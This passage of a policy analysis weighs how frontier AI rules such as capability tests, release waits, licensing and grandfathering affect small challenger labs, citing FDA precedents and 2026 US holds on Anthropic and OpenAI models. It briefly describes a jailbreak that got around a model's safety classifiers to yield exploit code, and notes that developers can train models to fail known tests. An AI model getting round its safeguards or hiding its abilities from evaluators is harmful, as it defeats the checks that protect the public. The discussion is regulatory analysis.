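A capability override would cover that case by placing the heavier duties on any developer whose model passed a set score on government tests, whatever its finances. On the 200 cyberattack tasks used earlier, Tern would stay in the lowest tier if its model completed 14 per cent, but would need a verifier if it completed 45 per cent. The lab with no sales would move up on the same score, provided the law required the test at the end of training rather than at release.

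For this to work, every covered developer has to run the tests, which the July bill doesn't require of the lowest tier. Officials, not developers, should choose the tests. Testing that cost $1 million would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of Tern's model. The verifier would be a much bigger expense, and Tern has no income, so the override would be harsh on it unless the government shared the verifier's cost.

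An override written only for models above 10^26 operations would still miss a future model like V3. Congress could require the tests starting at 10^25 operations, where the EU's systemic-risk class begins, and impose nothing else on developers whose models pass. On the May 2026 estimates, that would cover perhaps a dozen more models, and most of their developers would have nothing further to do. Even this lower threshold would miss V3, which used a third of 10^25 operations.

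Employees are another source of warnings, particularly at companies with no auditor. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the June draft would have protected whistleblowers across the whole industry, but the July bill dropped those protections. The July bill kept a confidential channel through which members of the public can report incidents. An engineer at the $12 billion lab could use that channel, but the bill would not protect her from being fired for it.

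## What a delay costs a new entrant

If no exemption covers Tern, it may have to wait before it can sell anything. The paperwork might cost a few million dollars, but the wait can cost far more.

### Adding up the parts

The cost of a wait can be estimated as

C = T × (W + S + V) + P × L

The table defines each term and gives values for two imagined firms. All the figures are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Tern | Incumbent |
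|---|---|---|---|
| C | Total cost of the wait | | |
| T | Length of the wait, in 30-day months | 1, 3 or 6 | 1, 3 or 6 |
| W | Spending wasted per month | $25 million | $20 million |
| S | Profit on sales missed per month | $5 million | $100 million |
| V | Later profit lost per month of delay, as rivals improve | $25 million | $200 million |
| P | Chance that the wait makes the firm miss a funding round | 2%, 5% or 30% | 0 |
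| L | Further loss if it does | $1 billion | None |

Tern has $600 million in cash when it finishes its model, and spends $50 million a month. Half of this spending goes to research on the next model, which continues during the wait. The other half is wasted because it goes to servers and sales staff with no customers to serve. Without the delay, Tern would have sold $20 million of access a month and kept 25 cents of each dollar as profit. The formula uses profit rather than sales because W already includes the cost of the idle servers.

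Tern also expects the model to earn $500 million over the rest of its life, and each month of delay takes 5 per cent off that. Economists have made similar estimates for drugs. *Why launching a new drug first is key* (Medlyn, 2015) describes a formula by David Ridley of Duke University that estimates a company's market share from its delay, advertising and order of entry. Nobody has comparable data for AI models, so the 5 per cent is a guess.

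The incumbent earns $20 billion a year from its existing models. Its new model would add $400 million a month in sales at the same margin, and $4 billion in later profit. It wastes little while it waits because its servers can run the older models, and it doesn't need new investors.

Tern does need them. After a 30-day wait it has $550 million, still enough to train another $500 million model. After 90 days it has $450 million, and after 180 days $300 million, so it has to raise money sooner, with fewer sales to show investors.

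For a 90-day wait, Tern's cost is 3 × $55 million, plus 5 per cent of $1 billion, or $215 million in all.

| Wait | Cost to Tern | Compared with its cash | Cost to incumbent | Compared with its yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $75 million | 13% | $320 million | 1.6% |
| 90 days | $215 million | 36% | $960 million | 4.8% |
| 180 days | $630 million | 105% | $1.92 billion | 9.6% |
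| Uncertain, average 90 days | $361 million | 60% | $960 million | 4.8% |

In the last row, the firm has a four in five chance of waiting 30 days and a one in five chance of waiting 330, which averages 90 days. The incumbent's expected cost is the same as for a fixed 90-day wait, because each extra month costs it the same amount. Tern's expected cost is two-thirds higher than for the fixed wait. After 330 days, Tern would have $50 million left, enough for one more month, and in this example it would have a 90 per cent chance of missing a funding round.

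A company can plan for a delay if it knows how long it will last. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* describes research by Smyth, McDonald and Falck-Zepeda on genetically modified crops. They concluded that businesses suspended further investment when decisions took more than six years, but that timely and consistent regulators did not create undue uncertainty. It also cites a study of novel foods, in which companies could still expect returns of about 16 to 26 per cent, roughly what they aim for, even though approval typically takes 12 to 18 months. Food ingredients keep their value much longer than AI models do, so an AI developer could tolerate only a much shorter wait.

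### A real challenger's accounts

Tern's finances resemble those of Z.ai, also called Zhipu, a Beijing developer of open-weight models. Z.ai raised HK$4.17 billion, about $530 million, when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports that in the first half of the year it spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development and lost 2.07 billion, or about $53 million and $51 million a month. A cash outflow of $50 million a month therefore seems realistic for a challenger, although a loss is not the same as cash going out. Z.ai's revenue averaged about $24 million a month, and it kept 26 per cent of that after the direct costs of serving customers.

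Some challengers have more time. Moonshot, a rival of Z.ai, had more than 10 billion yuan (well over $1 billion) in cash after a recent funding round. Incumbents can also be far larger than the one in the example. Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

Z.ai's case also shows that a good chance to raise money can be brief. The company released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, and its market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion that month. By 13 July it had sold about $4 billion of new shares, according to its lawyers, Linklaters (2026). At the end of August its share price was about 60 per cent below the June peak. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026) links the fall to stronger models from rivals, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

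A 30-day hold would have moved the release of GLM-5.2 to 16 July, after the share sale, and a 90-day hold would have moved it to mid-September. Z.ai might have raised the money anyway, but at half the share price it would have had to issue twice as many shares. One company in a volatile market isn't enough to estimate P in the formula, but this case suggests that even a short delay can matter if it comes at the wrong time.

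### Seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI tracks which model scores highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and the median lead was about seven weeks. A 30-day wait is about 60 per cent of the median lead. Of those 17 models, only o1 (98 days) and o1-mini (96 days) led for more than 90 days.

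Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Some leads would be longer if it counted only clear improvements.

If every developer has to wait 30 days, a seven-week lead still lasts seven weeks, because the leading model and the one that replaces it are both released 30 days late. A leader loses 30 days, about 60 per cent of its lead, only if its rivals don't have to wait. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, make a similar point about customers. A hold of up to 30 days under the voluntary June order would generally delay all of them at once, so it wouldn't by itself change which of them is ahead.

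Because Tern isn't the leader, it has more to fear from a free model as good as its own. The best open-weight models have trailed the closed leaders by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If Tern finishes its model two months behind the leaders, an equally good open model is likely to appear about two months later. A 30-day wait uses up half of that time and a 90-day wait uses up all of it. The loss of value could therefore be much more sudden than 5 per cent a month.

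The developer of the free model might not have to wait. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. That is less than a tenth of the usual American threshold, which Tern's model exceeds.

### Who waits longest at the FDA

The example assumes that both firms wait equally long, but officials may take longer over some applicants than others. Research on the FDA has found two opposite patterns.

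Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, studied 1,080 drugs with new active ingredients that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006. The later a drug entered the market for a disease, the longer the FDA took to approve it. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order added 3.6 months. (Using the logarithm means that going from second to fourth counts as much as going from tenth to twentieth.)

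The pattern depended heavily on the disease and hardly at all on the company, so the researchers favour an explanation based on pressure from patients rather than established companies' influence over the agency. Patients press hardest for the first treatment, and officials have less reason to hurry when several already exist. The researchers' theoretical model predicts the same advantage for early drugs even when later ones are better. The sample contains only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it can't show whether later entrants were also refused more often.

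Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, found a similar pattern in 693 drugs from 1977 onwards, with each successive drug for a disease taking about 2 per cent longer to review. At that rate, the tenth would take about 20 per cent longer than the first.

Stern found the reverse for medical devices, in a study of 847 high-risk devices of 249 types submitted between 1977 and 2007. The first device of a type spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in review than the first competitor to apply after its approval. The extra wait fell almost entirely on that first device. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016), the published version, gives the same figures.

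New technology explained little of the difference. Among heart devices, the first in a new FDA category took longer to review even when the agency already knew the technology. A lack of guidance seems to have mattered more. After the FDA published guidance on what it wanted to see for nine types of heart device, reviews became about six months shorter by Stern's most cautious estimate. But only 15 of the devices came after the guidance, and slow applications might still have been pending when she collected the data, which would make the later reviews look faster than they were.

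Stern estimates that the 7.2-month delay accounts for more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a device to market. This counts only the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, at 11.5 per cent a year. By the same method, a 90-day wait on Tern's $500 million model would cost about $14 million, a small addition to the $215 million above. Stern also roughly estimates that the delay costs 8 per cent of a device's lifetime revenue. This estimate is weaker because it is based on the share of one large company's yearly revenue that came from recent products, which does not measure how early a single product earns its money.

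In her model, a given delay costs a company more if it has less capital, so poorer companies would be expected to avoid going first. In the data, small private companies without a large parent made up a smaller share of first entrants than of followers. The shares were 10 and 19 per cent on one definition, 7 and 14 per cent on another, and 17 and 23 per cent on a third. None of these differences was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

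The first company to reach a new level of AI ability is usually an incumbent. If AI officials behaved as the FDA does with devices, incumbents would wait longest while officials worked out what to ask, and Tern would benefit from the precedents. If they behaved as the FDA does with drugs, an authority that had already approved five good chatbots would be in no hurry to approve Tern's. Much depends on whether the authority publishes what it has learned, because otherwise Tern can find out what officials want only by applying, while an incumbent already knows from its last application.

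### When a wait helps the followers

In the example, a 90-day wait costs the incumbent more than four times as much as it costs Tern, so the incumbent has a fair complaint too. Customers also lose more when the better model arrives late. A government that only added up the dollars would worry more about incumbents. But the incumbent can lose $960 million and carry on, while Tern may go out of business, which would leave its customers with one fewer supplier.

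Delaying the leaders can even help a follower catch up. Suppose the incumbent finishes a model on 1 January and Tern finishes an equally good one on 1 March.

| Who waits 90 days | Incumbent launches | Tern launches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 January | 1 March | Incumbent 59 days ahead |
| Both | 1 April | 30 May | Incumbent 59 days ahead |
| Incumbent only | 1 April | 1 March | Tern 31 days ahead |
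| Tern only | 1 January | 30 May | Incumbent 149 days ahead |

A wait helps Tern if it applies only to the incumbent, which could happen under a size exemption. Sorting models into classes by ability would not help Tern, because its model is as good as the incumbent's, but it would help a challenger with a weaker model. A wait hurts Tern most under firm licensing, if the incumbent already has its licence and Tern is still applying. When both wait, the order stays the same but Tern spends three more months without income.

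If only the leading closed developers had to wait 90 days before release, open-weight models would trail the best publicly available closed models by about one month instead of four. The gap in cyberattack skill is longer, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI. A wait that covered only American companies would similarly help Chinese ones.

These gains may be smaller than they look. An incumbent can still use its model internally during the wait, so its technical lead doesn't shrink. Followers also learn from the leaders' released models, sometimes by training on those models' outputs, and delaying a release delays that learning too.

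### Shortening the wait

European researchers have modelled giving medical device companies extra patent protection to make up for the time they lose in review. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports an estimate that a three-year extension for the riskiest devices would raise development effort by about 13 per cent. Similar protection would do little for Tern, because its model loses value when rivals overtake it, and protecting the model doesn't stop them. To help a company like Tern, an AI law has to shorten the wait or make it more predictable.

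One way is to set a deadline with deemed approval, so that the law treats the model as approved if officials miss the date. A 90-day deadline would remove the 330-day wait from the uncertain case above. Tern would then have a four in five chance of waiting 30 days and a one in five chance of waiting 90, and its expected cost would fall from $361 million to $103 million. The incumbent's would fall from $960 million to $448 million. But the public would bear the risk that the model is released before anyone has finished examining it, as it does under any waiting period.

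Officials short of time might also refuse a model as a precaution, or send a long list of questions on day 89 to stop the clock. The law could limit officials to one pause of fixed length. Wrongful refusals are harder to prevent. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, presents a theoretical model in which officials wrongly reject mainly small firms' products and wrongly approve mainly large firms' products when companies have little time for testing. The pattern reverses when testing is long. A deadline that rushed testing could therefore hurt Tern even as it shortened the wait. Carpenter traces flaws in American drug review to laws that tried to balance safety with prompt approval, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

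An authority can also let some applicants go first. Suppose it reviews one model at a time, each review takes 30 days, and three incumbents are ahead of Tern, so Tern launches after 120 days. If Tern then has a 10 per cent chance of missing a funding round, the wait costs it $320 million. Moving Tern to the front saves it $245 million, but delays each incumbent by another 30 days, which costs them $960 million in total. Giving challengers priority is therefore worthwhile only if the government puts a high value on having another competitor.

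Selling priority would give incumbents the early places, because cutting a wait from 90 days to 30 is worth $640 million to the incumbent in the example and $140 million to Tern. Companies can buy and sell the FDA's older priority vouchers, which Ridley and colleagues proposed. If Tern received such a voucher and sold it for $300 million, it would be better off financially but further behind in the market. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), a non-transferable FDA voucher launched in June 2025 offers a review in 30 to 60 days for products that advance national priorities. A non-transferable voucher would suit a government that wanted Tern's model on sale sooner.

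Reviewing a model while the developer is still training and testing it avoids most of these trade-offs. Suppose officials can do 60 days of a 90-day review early, including inspecting security and agreeing on the tests. Tern then waits 30 days after it finishes, and its cost falls from $215 million to $75 million. Officials do the same amount of checking, and no other developer has to wait longer, provided the authority has enough staff. Officials will spend some of their time on models that later change a great deal or that the developer abandons.

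Early review doesn't help if the delay comes at the end, when officials and the developer disagree about which results are good enough. It works best when the authority has already published its requirements, which is why Stern recommends publishing guidance earlier. If an AI authority issued its list of tests in October, Tern could prepare them during training and have fewer left to run when it finished on 1 March.

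## Fixed criteria and official discretion

A published list of tests helps Tern most if passing them guarantees permission to release. Suppose the law allows the release of any model that completes fewer than 20 per cent of the 200 cyberattack tasks. Tern can run the tasks itself and, if its model completes 14 per cent, promise its customers a launch date. If the law instead lets an official stop any model that poses an "unacceptable risk", Tern can cite the same score, but the official could still block the release after Tern has spent $500 million.

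Lawyers call a law with fixed criteria a rule and one that leaves the judgment to officials or judges a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while officials or judges work out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply or predict, so a rule is usually worth writing when the same situation arises often. Only a few models a year are trained with more than 10^26 operations, which favours judging each one separately. But a developer that predicts the judgment wrongly can lose hundreds of millions of dollars, which favours a rule.

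A developer can game a fixed test. If Tern knows the 200 tasks, it can train its model to fail them while leaving it good at similar ones. Tests also miss what people can do by combining a model with other tools, as OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) concedes about benchmark thresholds. And a badly chosen rule might stop every developer, even if it sounds reasonable. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that no developer can currently comply with a ban on any model that somebody can jailbreak, meaning prompt in a way that gets around its safeguards.

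An official with discretion can set a new test when she suspects that Tern has trained for the old one, and she can ignore a harmless failure. But the result then depends partly on whom she listens to, which helps applicants with good lawyers, former colleagues in her department and friends in the governing party. Challengers usually have fewer of these than incumbents.

### The theory of regulatory capture

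In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that applies to them, and that it mainly serves their interests. A few large companies each gain enough from a favourable decision to make lobbying worthwhile, while millions of customers each lose so little that they hardly notice. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use it to keep newcomers out.

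Fixed rules do not prevent capture, because incumbents can influence the drafting, as established barbers may have done with the diploma requirement Friedman described. Discretion makes capture harder to detect, because officials can give a different reason for each decision.

Incumbents sometimes support rules that also benefit the public, so their support alone is weak evidence of capture. To confirm capture in frontier AI, a researcher would have to show that decisions repeatedly departed from the safety evidence in the incumbents' favour, and that the incumbents had sought this. For the first, the best evidence would be that challengers waited longer or were refused more often than incumbents whose models had similar test results. The researcher would also have to rule out innocent explanations, such as weaker applications. Meeting records and early drafts would help show what the incumbents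 had sought.

Nobody has such data. The federal government's actions in June and July 2026 are the closest thing the United States has to a record of discretionary control over frontier models, and they involved only two developers.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the voluntary testing order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale, with smaller AI systems called classifiers blocking requests that looked like hacking.

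On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to particular parties in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national anywhere, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

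A second letter on 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). Axios, which saw the letter, reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

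Events before the first letter are less certain. Anthropic has confirmed that the dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Unnamed sources told Axios that Amazon and at least five other companies then called senior officials (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). One of these sources, who was close to Anthropic, said the government had known about the launch and had not objected. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it. But an unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to hold the models back. No published document settles which account is right.

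### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It said publicly that it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It also said it did not want this kind of process to become the default.

In a memo reported by The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff more bluntly that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The first group was about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

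The rest comes from unnamed sources. One source told Axios that two White House offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which recounts a report by The Information, Lutnick then warned Altman not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. If so, OpenAI had been negotiating with officials who could not give it a final answer.

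OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". But when the controls on Anthropic ended, Lutnick had posted that his officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The official's statement and Lutnick's can both be true, because Fable 5 was under a formal licence requirement and GPT-5.6 was not. Even so, a developer planning its next launch could hardly tell from these statements whether it needed permission.

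### Criteria, testing and appeal

The government published no test that either company's model had to pass. In his first letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The regulation he cited concerns a defined set of countries, but his order applied to foreigners from every country.

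It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions in which the department had treated remote access to software as outside its export rules.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the centre's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is unclear what standard the first version had failed. The centre also tested GPT-5.6, according to Axios's source.

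The change was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, so ordinary customers got a slightly worse product. A block rate is incomplete as a pass mark because, at exactly 99 per cent, somebody making 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. How much help they then get also matters, and Anthropic thinks it would be too little to be useful to an attacker.

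In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter gives no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The 2018 export law also exempts such decisions from most of the statute under which courts ordinarily review agency actions.

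The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion, a small company that makes tools for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before most courts could have decided whether he had the power to impose them. OpenAI had even less to appeal against because, officially, it had agreed to a request.

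### Defenders and critics

The fullest public defence came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who relied on conversations with people inside and outside the government. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

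On 12 June, a day before Sacks wrote, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In one case in Amazon's report, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

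If those tests are right, restricting Fable 5 could not have kept that particular ability from Chinese military intelligence. But the tests were Anthropic's own, and they don't fully address the government's concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a broader bypass of the safeguards would have given any customer the hacking skills that Anthropic had reserved for its partners. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, also points out how much depended on the safeguards, and he thinks the company should have agreed to check them again. That seems a good argument for a pause of a few days to investigate, but a weaker one for an open-ended order with no stated way to satisfy it.

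Uren's advice also shows that companies have reason to please officials who have discretion. He thought data and expert testimony would make no difference to the officials who mattered, so Anthropic needed to "manage upward". He may well have been right, but a company can't learn from a published standard which officials to please or how to please them.

Some critics support licensing in principle. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government may need to block dangerous models. It calls this "the worst version" of a licensing regime because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute.

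### Favouritism or capture

Several critics suspected that the order was a punishment. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. A federal judge found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the blacklisting was illegal retaliation, according to SAN, a news site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

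The hold on GPT-5.6 is evidence for Sacks's side, since a grudge against Anthropic would not explain why officials restricted OpenAI two weeks later. OpenAI did get gentler treatment, in that it negotiated before its launch and never had to withdraw a product from paying customers. But officials heard about the Amazon report only after Fable 5 was on sale, so the timing might explain the difference. The public record can't settle the question, partly because the government gave so few reasons.

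The events don't fit Stigler's theory well, because the burden fell on two incumbents. Amazon is also an unlikely suspect, since it has invested billions in Anthropic. Since then, Anthropic has been drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible. Anthropic has invited other developers to join and hopes the work will become a basis for industry-wide rules.

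Anthropic has also promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, and staff to work alongside government evaluators. OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios's source. If officials come to expect such support from every developer, Tern will have to provide it out of its $600 million in cash, even though nobody intended to exclude it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, proposes that developers inform the standards but that the government has the final say. That would help challengers only if officials also asked what each requirement would cost a small developer.

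### India's advisory of March 2024

India tried discretionary approval two years earlier and gave it up within two weeks. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Platforms had 15 days to report on compliance. The previous week, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

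The advisory did not define "under-tested", and it set no test for permission and no deadline for a decision. Start-up founders, including Aravind Srinivas of the AI search company Perplexity, objected at once. On 4 March the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, posted that the requirement was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. The advisory did not contain that exemption, so the only evidence of it a start-up could show an investor was a social media post. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked platforms to label unreliable models.

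The ministry could correct its mistake quickly because it had issued an advisory rather than a statute. For the same reason, it had been able to announce the requirement without first asking start-ups how it would affect them.

### Five safeguards

A legislature can keep some discretion and still limit the harm it does. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Safeguard | What officials must do | Cost in flexibility |
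|---|---|---|
| Published tests | Announce the abilities they test and the pass marks, but keep the exact tasks secret | They can't easily refuse a model for a danger nobody foresaw |
| Written reasons | Give the developer the evidence and the conditions for lifting an order within three days | They must commit themselves while the facts are still unclear |
| Deadlines | Let an emergency order lapse after 14 days unless they renew it with new findings | An order may lapse before the tests are finished |
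| Appeal | Defend the order before an independent panel within ten days | Their few experts spend time on hearings instead of testing |
| Equal treatment | Run the same test on comparable models within 14 days, then restrict every model that fails or explain the exception | They can't deal with one urgent case and leave the rest for later |

Two Republican and two Democratic members of the House have already raised most of these with Lutnick. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for his criteria, evidence and timetable. They also asked who would make the decision and whether he had tested other models against the same standard.

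Under the table's time limits, Anthropic would have had the evidence by 15 June and a hearing by 22 June, and officials would have had to test models such as GPT-5.5 by 26 June. If those models produced the same exploit code, officials would have had to restrict them too or explain publicly why Fable 5 was different. They might have had a good explanation, since Fable 5 had stronger abilities behind its safeguards.

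Secrecy is a weak reason for withholding evidence from the developer. Publishing a working jailbreak would let attackers use it, but the developer has to see the jailbreak to fix the flaw. Officials can give the developer the full details and publish only a summary.

The first safeguard has the biggest drawback, because the danger that matters may be one that nobody thought to test for. Officials could have a short-term power to stop a model for a reason outside the published list, but they would have to add a test for it before the order expired. This would give them the most freedom in the first days, when they know least. Developers would learn about the new requirement at the same time as everyone else.

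These safeguards would not have helped OpenAI, because they apply to orders and it received a request. A company that expects to need the same officials' goodwill next year will find a request hard to refuse. The law could require officials to put any request to delay or limit a release in writing, and to publish it with their reasons within a week. This would limit the private bargaining that OpenAI considered its quickest route to a full release.

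## Rules for models already on the market

Treating comparable models equally is harder when some are already on sale, because customers depend on those models and their developers built them under the old rules. Legislatures therefore often let existing products continue under the old rules, temporarily or permanently, a practice called grandfathering. This spares incumbents a sudden disruption but does not help a challenger with nothing on the market.

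### A model, a family or a company

The narrowest exemption lets an incumbent keep selling the version of a model it had on sale when the law took effect, but later versions need review. A wider exemption covers the model's whole family, so updates are exempt too. The widest covers the company, which gets a licence without showing that it meets the new standard and can use that licence for future models.

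Exempting a whole company protects incumbents most, because the exemption can last indefinitely. Exempting a model family protects an incumbent for as long as it can keep improving the same model. Exempting a single version gives much less protection, because rivals soon overtake that version.

Under notification or registration, an exemption saves an incumbent only some paperwork, so there is little reason to grant one. New York makes large developers register to keep operating a frontier model in the state, however old the model is. A waiting period can't delay a model that is already out, so lawmakers only have to decide whether updates must wait. Exemptions have the largest effect under licensing, because they let some companies sell without the permission others need. An exemption for a model family then matters most if officials approve each product, and an exemption for a company if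 they license the firm.

### The EU's two-year grace period

Under Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act, developers that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. Models placed on the market from 2 August 2025 onward had to comply immediately. The EU amended the article in 2026 but did not change this deadline, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, an unofficial copy of the text.

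The amendment did change the rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The cut-off for being on the market used to be 2 August 2026, but it now moves with the start of the high-risk rules, so postponing those rules lets more systems qualify.

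The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the grace period broadly. It covers a model's whole life, and the provider's own retraining doesn't count as creating a new model. On this reading, an incumbent could launch a model in July 2025, retrain it heavily in 2026, and still have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines don't bind the courts, however, and Orrick notes that under an earlier draft, a provider's own modifications could have created a new model.

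A company that modifies another provider's model gets less relief than the original provider. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a modified version shares the grace period if both it and the original were on the market before 2 August 2025. If a company modifies the same original in 2026, using more than a third of the compute used to train it, that company becomes the provider of a new model that missed the cut-off and would probably have to comply at once.

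The guidelines give "particular consideration" to newcomers, meaning companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, so that they can launch on time. But this is only a promise about how officials will behave, and it gives a company no date to show investors. Developers of old models get a more definite concession. They don't have to retrain a model where that is impossible, or where information about its training data is missing or too burdensome to recover, as long as they disclose and justify the gap.

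### Old devices and old chemicals

When Congress created the three classes of medical device in 1976, it intended high-risk devices to go through full premarket approval. But high-risk types already on sale by 28 May 1976 could keep using 510(k) clearance, the lighter route that compares a device with an older one. This exemption had no end date and lasted until the FDA either required full approval for that type or moved it to a lower class.

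The FDA was slow to act, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), criticized it repeatedly. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) noted that the FDA had not imposed the approval requirement on high-risk devices from before 1976. In 1990 Congress told the agency to re-examine the remaining types and set a schedule. Yet in the five fiscal years to 2007, the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions by the lighter route and approved 170 original applications by the strict one, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009). The class III devices that took the lighter route were more likely than devices in lower classes to be implants or to keep patients alive.

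In October 2008, 20 of the device types that had recently used the lighter route could still do so, and the FDA gave no date for completing its work on them. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) counted 25 eligible types, 35 years after the law passed, and urged the agency to stop letting them use that route.

This exemption favoured old designs more than old companies, because a newcomer could also use it if its device was similar enough to an old one. An AI law could likewise let Tern release any model that resembled an exempt one. That would help Tern enter the market, but it could also spread a dangerous ability that no official had examined.

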